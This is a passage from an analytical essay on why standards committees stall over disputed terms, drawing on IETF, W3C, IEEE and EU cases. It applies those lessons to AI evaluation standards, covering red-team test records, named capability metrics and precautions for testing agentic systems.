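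The next calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that neither side changes its behaviour. Suppose new technology overtakes the draft after 24 months on average, with the same chance every month. The dispute ends at a rate of 1/12 a month and the technology arrives at a rate of 1/24, so the chance that the dispute ends first is (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/24), or two-thirds. But the committee also has to write the text and hold its ballots. The table adds an invented 18 months for that work and gives the chance that the committee finishes before the technology overtakes the draft.

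| Average time before the technology overtakes the draft | With the dispute alone | With 18 months of ordinary work alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 75% | 61% | 45% |
| 24 months | 67% | 47% | 31% |
| 12 months | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| 6 months | 33% | 5% | 2% |

If the technology changes about once a year, a committee that never argues has only a 22 per cent chance of finishing in time. The dispute halves that chance, but the ordinary work lowers the chance of finishing more than the dispute does. In practice, a company that would benefit even from its rival's standard would give way sooner if it feared ending up with none, and a company that wanted no standard would hold out longer.

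The simple model has other weaknesses. It also has solutions in which one side gives way at once. Levin pointed out that if winning is worth 5 to one side and 10 to the other, the side that cares less wins two times out of three, an odd result that arises because each side's rate of quitting depends on its opponent's prize. Levin thought it might be more realistic for the side that cares less to drop out immediately. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that the drawn-out solution disappears if the running payoffs vary randomly and the two sides would get different amounts from quitting. The formula *v*/(2*c*) therefore helps show what makes disputes longer or shorter, but it cannot forecast how long a particular committee will take.

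### What happened when companies joined the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) used the IETF's archives to study 2,601 drafts that its working groups received between 1993 and 2003, leaving out any that nobody revised. The figures here come from the 2010 manuscript, not the version that the American Economic Review published in 2012. The share of IETF participants who came from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001, as the Internet changed from a research network into a business.

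Simcoe measured how commercial each working group was by the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might have had harder problems than academic ones, so Simcoe used Informational and Experimental RFCs as a control group. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them.

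Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to last, and the control documents took 595. Those times grew by 49 days a year for standards and 31 for the control documents. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the control documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months, for a typical standard.

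The estimate changes with the method but stays positive. It falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares only drafts from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 with an adjustment for authors who may have moved contested drafts to the other track. The delays were longest for protocols close to the user, such as application protocols, where companies were building products. They were small or absent for the protocols that route traffic, many of which engineers had settled before companies became involved.

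Drafts with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer than those in the control group. Simcoe suggested that such authors have less to offer in a bargain. A company can give way in one working group in return for support in another, but a professor who works on a single standard cannot.

Simcoe's study is the best statistical evidence that interests slow committees down, but it has two limits. First, its control group was probably not free of conflict. After MARID closed, the IETF published SPF and Sender ID as Experimental RFCs because people could not agree on either. Those documents are too recent for Simcoe's data, but if earlier disputes ended the same way, the true effect of commercial interests is probably larger than the main estimate. Second, and more important here, Simcoe did not record what people were arguing about, so the study cannot show whether a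 disputed term adds to the delay that the companies' interests would have caused anyway.

The control documents also slowed, by 31 days a year, although there was little to gain by delaying them. About 60 per cent of the slowdown in standards may therefore have had nothing to do with rivalry.

### Drafting times since 2003

IETF documents now take much longer to produce than in the 1990s. Christian Huitema, in a study published by the RFC Editor in January 2021, randomly sampled 20 RFCs from each of 1998, 2008 and 2018. In the 2018 sample, working group discussion took about 80 per cent of the time, and the rest was split equally between wider review and editing. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, used the records of 5,707 RFCs published since 2001.

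| Study | What it measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simcoe | Average days from first to last draft, for standards first submitted that year | 490 (1993) | 1,002 (2001) |
| RFC Editor | Median days from first draft to publication, for RFCs published that year | 365 (1998) | 1,221 (2018) |
| McQuistin and colleagues | Average days from first draft to publication, for RFCs published that year | 469 (2001) | 1,170 (2020) |

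Simcoe's figure for 2001 is more than twice that of McQuistin and colleagues, partly because Simcoe grouped documents by the year they started, so the 2001 figure includes slow drafts that came out years later. Huitema found a median of 1,081 days in 2008, so most of the slowdown had happened by then.

A growing commercial presence cannot explain most of the later increase. Companies already supplied over 80 per cent of participants in 2001, and even a rise to 100 per cent would add only about 156 days by Simcoe's main estimate, while the average time grew by about 700. The effect of each percentage point may have grown, as Simcoe found it did during the 1990s, but there are other plausible causes. McQuistin and colleagues found that newer RFCs impose more requirements and depend on more earlier documents. Huitema counted about eight people at a typical IETF meeting for every RFC published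 in 1998, and about five in 2018, so each document may get less attention.

Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, estimated six to eight years per RFC, which is hard to reconcile with the little over three years found by the two studies from 2021. Huston also reported that the drafts then in the IETF's repository had been there for 825 days on average, and that only about one draft in five ever becomes an RFC.

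Discussions that peak late have also become more common at the IETF, according to *Behind the drafts* (Ramirez, 2025), which sorted 6,971 email discussions by when most of the messages arrived. AIPREF's failed last call in September 2025 followed this pattern. A late peak delays a group more than an early one because the group has to reopen text it thought it had finished.

### Testing both explanations on the seven cases

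If words cause the delay, a dispute should end once somebody fixes the wording. If interests cause it, people should change their positions when the stakes change, even if the wording stays the same. Several of the seven cases include a change in either the wording or the stakes.

The radio dispute is the clearest example of interests causing delay. When the FCC settled the measurement question in March 2005, support for MB-OFDM did not rise. Both camps had already invested in chips, and either choice would have given one of them a head start. The contest would have been just as bitter with any wording of the rule, or with no rule at all.

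The dispute over "tracking" also suggests that interests caused the delay. The advertising industry changed its interpretation of the Do Not Track signal (`DNT: 1`) as more users sent it, although nothing about the word "tracking" had changed. Most companies still did not comply after the group agreed on a definition.

The advertisers also broke an assumption of the war-of-attrition models, that both sides would rather have either standard than none. A company that earns money while the committee argues loses nothing from delay, so it never has a reason to give way. Levin's notes include such players, who never quit. A rational opponent who becomes sure of facing one should drop out at once. Jonathan Mayer and the other advocates could not be sure, because the industry kept submitting proposals.

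MARID gives mixed evidence. The disagreement over addresses began before the dispute over Microsoft's patent licence and outlasted it. Choosing an address was a real technical question, and many participants would have earned nothing from either answer. But the licence made losing much worse for open-source projects, which could have accepted the rival design if the licence had let them implement it. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the licence lowered *L*, the loser's share, and so raised vested interest.

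The argument over "information resource" is the hardest case for the interests explanation. Little money depended on it, yet it outlasted every other dispute. The simple model can explain this, since a small prize leads to a long dispute if the parties lose almost nothing by waiting. A standing panel with no deadline and no customers waiting lost very little by delaying. But the prize then has to include things such as pride, conviction and the software that Berners-Lee would have had to rewrite. Nobody has measured the prize or the losses from waiting in any of the seven cases, and the model is hard to prove wrong if it can explain every long dispute by assuming that those losses were small enough.

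Ambiguous wording better explains why this dispute kept restarting than conflicting interests do. The 2005 rule used a term that could be read two ways, so the question came back whenever a publisher asked what the rule required.

The makers of memory chips and operating systems had something to lose in the IEEE's ballot on "megabyte", but they cast no votes and then carried on as before. Their interests didn't affect the committee's speed, though they strongly affected whether anyone used the result. The definition of "risk" was already set in law, and the committee was late mainly because of its schedule, scope and staffing.

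In April 2026 the AIPREF group dropped several vague terms, such as "large", on which nobody's income depended. The category for AI answers in the same document has been in dispute since the summer of 2025. It is no vaguer than the deleted terms, but publishers lose readers to those answers and search companies want to keep showing them. The term "search" is a partial exception, since a good deal of money depends on it, yet the group had provisionally agreed on most of its definition by November 2026.

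Seven cases cannot show how often each cause operates, especially since all of them involve a disputed word. A broader sample of stalled standards would include many fights between companies in which every term was clear. In these seven, interests best explain why people refused to give way and why companies ignored finished standards. Unclear words caused a separate problem by letting a group believe it had agreed when it had not.

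### When loose terms help

Some sociologists would question whether committees need agreed definitions at all. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea of "boundary objects" in a 1989 study of the early decades of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. Several groups share a boundary object, and each uses it in its own way. It is loose enough to fit each group's needs and stable enough that all of them recognise it as the same thing.

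The museum relied on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from the work. One of its boundary objects was the map of California. The collectors' maps marked trails and campsites and the biologists' maps were shaded to show ecological zones, but both had the same outline. The groups could work together for years without agreeing on what mattered about California.

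Several terms in the seven cases worked like this for a while. For decades, managers and safety engineers each used "risk" with a definition that suited their own work. Programmers and disk makers used "megabyte" differently without much trouble as long as few people had to convert between the two meanings. A loose name also helps start a project. Fewer people might have come to the first workshop on Do Not Track if the invitation had defined "tracking".

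The idea stops working when one group has to act on what another group meant. That happened when Sender ID applied SPF's records to a different address, and it happens in the kennel example when somebody merges the two databases. It did not happen at the museum, because the collectors never had to navigate by the shading on the biologists' maps.

A loose term also causes problems when it decides who complies. A website that misreads "tracking" may break its promise to users, and a company that misreads "risk" may sell an unlawful product, whereas a collector who misread a biologist's map broke no rule. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, also set strict rules for how collectors recorded each specimen. The forms they filled in left little room for interpretation, so they could keep their own reasons for taking part.

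Global Privacy Control similarly uses a fixed header, and each state's law defines what it means. The AI training signal that four companies backed in October 2026 also has a fixed line, but no law defines its meaning, so OpenAI and Google can each interpret it differently.

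## Ways to end a dispute over terms, and which suit AI evaluation standards

In none of the finished cases did one side persuade the other. Committees got past a disputed term by changing something around it, such as the word itself, the people who decided or the kind of document they published. The seven groups tried these ways out:

| Way out | Who tried it | Cost | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
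| A new word for one meaning | IEC, with "mebibyte" | "Megabyte" stayed ambiguous | A meaning that had no name of its own |
| Rival versions as experiments | IETF, with SPF and Sender ID | Six years before anyone published a comparison | Mail operators could choose separately |
| Rules for each use instead of one definition | W3C, for data about things and their web pages | Low uptake | Publishers willing to document every property |
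| A legal definition | The EU, with "risk" | Drafters started before the law was final | A legislature willing to act |
| A small drafting group | CEN and CENELEC | Other experts lost influence | Too early to tell |
| A deal outside the committee | Four AI companies, with the training signal | It left out search and AI answers | The companies that had to act supported it |

Committees elsewhere have tried five more, and some of these suit AI evaluation better.

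### Deleting the term: IPv6 "site-local" addresses

Internet engineers once reserved a block of addresses in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, for traffic that should stay inside one "site". The block started at FEC0, and two organisations could both use the address FEC0::1, much as two office buildings can each have a room 101. But on a laptop connected to both networks, FEC0::1 could refer to either machine. The addresses also leaked out in emails and web pages, where they were meaningless or pointed to the wrong machine.

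A clear boundary for a "site" would have helped, but nobody could define one. Huitema and Carpenter (2004), in *Deprecating Site Local Addresses* (RFC 3879), asked whether a site was a whole corporate network or a single location, and whether it included the servers a company places outside its inner firewall. People placed the edge of a site according to security, routing, administration or even funding. After years of argument, Huitema and Carpenter concluded that consensus probably could not be reached.

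In March 2003 the chairs of the IPv6 working group asked a meeting in San Francisco, and then the mailing list, whether to deprecate (phase out) site-local addresses. The combined count was 155 in favour and 56 against. This counted as rough consensus at the IETF, but the same split would have narrowly failed a technical vote at IEEE 802 or a ballot at ISO.

Tony Hain, a participant, appealed, arguing that people had voted yes to different things, some to get rid of duplicate addresses and others to get rid of the idea that an address should work only within a limited area. The appeal went up through the IETF to the Internet Architecture Board. In its response, the IAB (2003) acknowledged that the agenda had given little warning of the proposal and that nobody had written a document on the effects of complete removal. It still rejected the appeal, because a group has to agree on the answer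 to a question but not necessarily on the reasons for it. No IETF rule required stronger consensus to remove a technology than to adopt one. In *Response to IAB Appeal*, Hain (2003) replied that there had been no decision, since the question had no consistent technical basis.

Hain had a point. People with opposite views had also voted for the TAG's 2005 rule on "information resource", and the resulting ambiguity caused years of trouble. Ambiguity did less harm here because Huitema and Carpenter then spelled out what the decision meant. New products had to stop giving the block special treatment, existing networks could go on using it, and nobody could reassign it without a further IETF standard.

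The replacement needed no definition of a site. *Unique Local IPv6 Unicast Addresses* (RFC 4193; Hinden and Haberman, 2005) has each network generate a random 40-bit number and include it in its addresses. If *N* networks connect to one another, the chance that any two have picked the same number is about 1 − exp(−*N*²/2⁴¹). That is roughly 5 in a billion for 100 networks and 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. The RFC still uses the word "site", but no software has to work out where a site ends, because each network's owner decides what the firewall lets through.

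The change took 31 months from the San Francisco meeting to the replacement. It worked because the engineers could identify the term's purpose, which was to give networks private addresses that kept working without an internet provider, and could achieve it another way. If a group deletes a word without replacing its function, the argument moves to another word, as happened in the Do Not Track group when "context" replaced "tracking".

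### Changing the decision rule: RFC 3929

In October 2004, a month after the IETF closed MARID, Hardie (2004), in *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF* (RFC 3929), proposed four procedures for groups that agree they must choose but cannot agree on the choice:

- Five outsiders who have not posted to the group's mailing list for a year rank the proposals, normally within a month.
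- A mixed team does the same, with one representative of each proposal, five outsiders and a chair appointed by the IETF's leadership.
- A single volunteer from the group, drawn by lot, decides alone.
- The body that assigns internet numbers picks at random, if the choice has no technical content.

The procedures that use a lottery come close to the immediate random choice that Farrell and Saloner found better than a committee when the sides are evenly matched. The IETF had already chosen the prefix that marks domain names in non-Latin scripts at random.

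However, a group has to reach rough consensus to use any of these procedures. Hardie acknowledged the objection that a group unable to agree on a technical question might not agree on a procedure either, and answered that by then the group has to choose between some result and failure.

That answer was tested in 2013, when the IETF's RTCWEB group was writing standards for video calls in web browsers. The group needed a video codec (a method of compressing video) that every product would support. The candidates were H.264, which came with patent royalties, and VP8, which Google offered free. The chairs' earlier *Video Codec Selection Plan* had named RFC 3929 as the fallback. In *Proposed Video Selection Process*, Westerlund (2013) then reported for the three chairs, including Hardie, that they no longer expected the group to consent to an external review team. They proposed a ranked vote instead,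 open to anyone who had attended a session or sent one email to the list.

That vote also needed the group's consent, and the group never held it. Instead, the chairs surveyed participants on the options, and the group was still divided a year later. No group appears to have completed any of Hardie's four procedures. The draft by Nottingham and Resnick would make voting even less acceptable, because anyone can recruit supporters.

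The way out came from separating terms. Roach (2014), in *MTI Video Codec*, proposed different duties for three categories that another RTCWEB draft had already defined:

| Category | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| WebRTC user agent | A browser | Support both codecs |
| WebRTC device | A mobile app that makes video calls | Support both, until one becomes clearly royalty-free |
| WebRTC-compatible endpoint | Equipment that only connects to the others | Support whatever it likes |

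Roach had discussed the plan with people from Cisco, Google and Mozilla, who held the three main positions, and thought fatigue had made them more willing to settle. At the group's meeting that November, more people hummed for the text than against it, and the chair declared rough consensus, subject to confirmation on the mailing list. Nokia had said it would not license its patents on VP8, and according to the IETF's minutes, an Apple participant said the company would not ship a technology whose patent holder had refused to license it. But Apple's browser added VP8 for video calls in 2019.

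The royalty clause was also useful. When someone at the meeting asked whether a working group could bind the IETF to a future decision, the chairs answered that the clause would prompt the IETF to reconsider but not commit it to a change. Drafters can therefore state in advance which event should reopen a question.

### Overruling: Decentralized Identifiers

A Decentralized Identifier (DID) is a string such as `did:example:123` that names a person, organisation or thing without a central registry. The middle part names a "method", a set of rules for creating the identifier and looking it up. The W3C's specification defined the format but left the methods to others. Google, Apple and Mozilla filed Formal Objections after the document reached Proposed Recommendation in August 2021. *Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, notes from the IIW identity workshop, quotes Google's objection that the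 specification is useful only together with methods, which need specifications of their own.

Manu Sporny, an editor of the DiD 1.0 specification, counted 40 member companies that supported publication and three that objected. W3C staff tried to mediate but failed. According to W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022), the Director considered input from the objectors, the working group and the TAG, and overruled all three objections on 30 June. The W3C published the standard on 19 July, 11 months after the Proposed Recommendation.

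Supporters of DIDs were angry about the procedure. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that the three companies had rarely taken part in the working group and had not raised their objections there. In an open letter, Sporny also complained that under the W3C's new Council system, companies could help judge their own objections. Neither complaint bears on whether Google was right about the missing methods, since an objection can be correct even when it comes late.

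The ratio of supporters to objectors, 40 to 3 or otherwise, matters less than whether the objectors control something the standard needs. Overruling the three objectors to DIDs worked in the sense that people who wanted DIDs could build them anyway, since the software that creates and checks these identifiers doesn't have to be part of a browser. The chairs of the Do Not Track group overruled the companies that would have had to obey the signal, and few websites followed the resulting text.

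An overruled objection can still influence later decisions. W3C (2026) reported in June that a Council had overruled the objection to the digital credentials specification's reliance on an ISO/IEC document. The Council agreed with the objector that standards should generally not depend on documents that are not freely available. It allowed an exception for reasons specific to this case, so a later group can't easily cite the decision as a precedent.

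### Revising continuously: HTML after XHTML 2

In 2002 the W3C began publishing drafts of XHTML 2, a successor to HTML, the language used to write web pages. XHTML 2 was not compatible with existing pages, and it used the strict syntax of XML, under which a browser that finds one mistake in a page stops and reports an error. Browser makers wanted to extend HTML instead. After a W3C workshop rejected that approach in June 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up a separate group called the WHATWG.

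Ian Hickson, who edited the WHATWG's HTML draft, changed the text whenever browser makers' experience or public comments gave him reason to. The W3C adopted the draft as the basis for its own HTML work in 2007 and announced in 2009 that it would let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire. In 2011 the WHATWG dropped version numbers and began calling its text a living standard. The W3C kept publishing numbered editions of HTML until 2019, when the two organisations agreed that the WHATWG would maintain the only version.

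Although this dispute was about the direction of a language, continuous revision also helps when people dispute the meaning of a word. A participant who loses an argument over a definition can raise it again when there is new evidence, instead of waiting years for the next edition. In the war-of-attrition model, this makes winning worth less, so participants have less reason to hold out.

The method depends on a few organisations that all implement the same text and can easily change their software. For HTML, these were the browser makers, who now also run the WHATWG. People who use the Web but don't make browsers have less influence. Laws and contracts can't easily cite a text that may change any day, so the WHATWG also publishes dated snapshots.

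### Starting from a fuller text: NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which its staff collect public comments, write a complete text and offer it to a formal standards body as a starting point. The candidate subjects included documenting datasets and models, testing and evaluating AI, and AI concepts and terminology. NIST published an outline of the text on testing that summer. The pilot has mainly produced outlines and drafts, so nobody can yet say whether it shortens the later stages. Under ISO's 36-month limit, a project that started from a NIST text in 2026 would have until 2029 to reach the approval stage.

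Older cases suggest that starting from a fuller text helps only modestly. The W3C began its HTML work in 2007 from a long, detailed WHATWG text, but did not publish HTML5 as a standard until 2014. In the Do Not Track group, the choice of a base text became the main dispute, because both camps knew that whoever wrote the first draft would also set its vocabulary. A fuller text probably saves the most time when no rival text exists.

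A zero draft from a US agency must now also use the term "Super Intelligence", and an international committee would have to change it back throughout.

### Choosing a route for "red teaming", "capability" and "agent"

For "red teaming", a standard needs a test procedure instead of a definition. Buyers and regulators take the term as assurance that somebody tried hard to break the system, and a standard can provide that assurance by requiring a record of what the testers did. An invented entry might read: "Three chemists, 40 hours each, ordinary user access, aim: usable instructions for making a poison, two successes." Readers wouldn't need to know whether the testers count automated refusal tests or doctors' ordinary questions as red teaming, because the entry for either would show what was done. ISO's drafters could then keep "red teaming" in the title of Part 7 but out of its requirements,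 and Part 8 could refer to the records.

The records do not show how much testing is enough. Forty hours may be plenty for a shopping assistant and far too little for a model with advanced chemistry capabilities, depending on how much risk people will accept. A legislature or regulator has to decide that, as the EU did when it defined "risk". The AI Act does not specify the amount of adversarial testing, so the regulator must decide.

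For "capability", the best solution is to give each measurement its own name, as with video codecs. The same model can score 20 per cent per attempt or 67 per cent for at least one success in five. A standard could call the first "single-attempt success" and the second "best-of-five success", and require one of those names wherever a score appears. Committees could even choose the number of attempts by lot, since five and ten are equally arbitrary. Drawing lots before anyone has run the tests would prevent companies from arguing for the number that makes their models look best.

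Capability scores also need dated versions, because tests stop being useful as models improve, as Humanity's Last Exam did in under two years. A standard could describe the method and list the benchmarks, with their versions and conditions, in a separate register. ISO already does something like this for country codes, which a maintenance agency updates between editions. Drafters could borrow the idea behind Roach's royalty clause and have the committee review a benchmark as soon as any model scores above, say, 70 per cent.

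"Agent" resembles "site". Each definition follows a different boundary, such as whether a system uses tools, works in a loop, plans, or acts on somebody's behalf, and these do not coincide. A committee could spend years choosing among them. But an evaluator wants to know whether a system is an agent mainly to decide which precautions to take, and a standard can attach each precaution directly to what the system does. For instance:

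| During the test, the system can | The tester has to |
|---|---|
| Run code or change files | Isolate it from other computers |
| Take several steps without a person's approval | Set a limit on steps and record each one |
| Send messages or spend money | Give it dummy accounts |

Under these rules, nobody has to decide whether a chatbot that searches the Web once is an agent. A product that answers one question in a single step but works on the next for an hour gets the precautions for the longer task. But the table covers only abilities its drafters thought of, so it too would need regular review.

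Overruling suits AI evaluation less well. Outside evaluators cannot test models thoroughly unless developers give them access, and if a committee overruled the main laboratories, the laboratories could ignore the result, as the advertisers did. Overruling becomes practical where a law gives companies a reason to comply, as the presumption of conformity does in the EU.

### Signs that a route is failing

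When removing a contested term hasn't settled a dispute, the first sign is usually that the same argument resumes over another word. If a committee removes "agent" from its requirements and members then begin to dispute what counts as a "step", the boundary of "agent" still matters to someone for a reason the draft hasn't addressed.

New terms fail when people don't use them, and this shows up in companies' announcements rather than in the standard. Most people never adopted "gibibyte", and reports on models could just as easily drop "best-of-five" and print "67 per cent capability" in the headline. Dated versions fail when reports cite a benchmark without its date, or when nobody updates the register, much as the IEEE let its standard on binary prefixes become inactive.

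A test procedure is failing if scores improve but the problems they should predict do not become rarer. Evaluators can check this only if they also collect reports from actual use. Leaving a term's definition to the law fails if two regulators interpret it differently, because a company then needs two sets of tests.

Nottingham and Resnick say a chair may repeat a failed call for consensus, but repetition cannot turn unanswered objections into consensus. If a second call on much the same text brings the same objections, the group should probably try another way to end the dispute. They would also let a group reopen a settled decision only for new information, such as a change in circumstances, and not because new people have joined. That rule would protect agreed definitions when attendance grows as quickly as it did in AIPREF, while still letting a group reopen a definition when the technology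 changes.

### The risk of fixing a bad measure

A committee that hurries may put a poor test into a standard. The bias test BBQ, for example, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. If a standard had required it, developers would have had a good reason to train for it and little reason to look for bias elsewhere. In Europe, a weak test in a harmonised standard would also give weak products a legal advantage.

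The usual reply is that without a standard, the largest firms will choose the measures, and this is largely true. Companies choose which benchmarks to report when they release a model, one testing firm's meaning of "hallucination rate" is already in use, and the four companies behind the training signal left out the uses that publishers care most about.

But the reply does not show that a bad standard is better than none. A company can drop a discredited benchmark at its next release, whereas ISO normally reviews a published standard only every five years. Laws and contracts may cite the standard in the meantime.

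The two concerns apply to different parts of a standard. Committees can quickly write rules for reporting a test, such as stating the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the benchmark's version, because these rules are hard to get badly wrong. They also let outsiders check the figures that large firms choose to publish. Setting pass marks early is more dangerous, because a company that meets one can stop looking for problems.

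Committees could test the measures themselves in a trial period, like the two years the IEEE gave its binary prefixes. They would have to decide beforehand what result would count as failure and who would collect the evidence, which the IETF did not do for SPF and Sender ID.
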